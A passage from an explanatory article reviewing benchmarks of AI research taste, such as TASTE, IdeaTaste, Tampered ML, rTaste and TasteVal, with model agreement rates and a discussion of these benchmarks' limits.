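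Before the discussions, researchers in different pairs preferred the same proposal 53 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Afterwards the figure was 49 per cent, so discussion alone did not produce agreement. Agreement was higher, at 68 per cent, only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only the confident judgements where the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77 per cent of the time. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83 per cent.

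The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, and most others scored close to 50 per cent. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even the best result is barely above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The models focused on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although the researchers' instructions said not to. This may explain part of the gap. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, that means it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right.

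The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers discussed the proposals and the models did not. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. A commenter calculated that the researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, which is little time to form a considered opinion.

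High agreement shows that researchers share a standard, and a model that matched their judgments could save them time by giving similar feedback. But agreement doesn't show that the standard is right, because the labels record what researchers preferred, not how the experiments turned out. Emergent communication researchers given the same test in 2018 might have agreed strongly that proposals for raising compositionality were promising. Baig and colleagues also had to discard the pairs on which researchers were unsure or saw little difference. A benchmark built on agreement leaves out most of the proposals that divide experts, which is where Lotfi and colleagues would look for new ideas.

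The recorded discussions suggest why researchers disagreed. In 23 per cent of cases they disagreed about factual predictions, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21 per cent they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in 17 per cent one of them had misread the proposal. Experiments could settle the disagreements about predictions but not those about weights.

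Other benchmarks use later events instead of expert opinion. *TastyBench* asks models to predict how fast papers gather citations, but acknowledges that this is probably a flawed measure of a good project. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives models the literature up to 2025 and scores their proposals by how closely they match what the same research communities published in 2026. The proposals matched the communities' topics but rarely their concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from a model gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper, which suggests that these were weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. But such a test rewards predicting fashion. For example, a 2018 proposal to study compositionality in referential games would have closely matched the next two years of publications.

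Researchers can measure judgement more firmly when a question has a right answer. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiments from published papers, planted a flaw in a copy of each, and asked models which version was sounder. Claude Opus 5 was right 77.9 per cent of the time. Models tended to prefer a flawed design if it looked more specific or more conventional. *rTaste* (2026) had models propose five cheap experiments based on a recent paper, then compared the models' expectations with the result of every experiment. The models were worse at judging their own proposals than at making them.

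In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight fixed research problems and measured how much computing time each needed to reach a given result. A separate program wrote all the code, so only the choice and interpretation of experiments differed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

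Language models have therefore done best on the part of research taste that gives quick feedback, which is the part Nanda expects people to learn fastest. Testing whether someone can choose a research programme would require many past programmes with known outcomes, each described only as it looked at the start. Language models would be hard to test this way, because their training data includes how most of those programmes ended.
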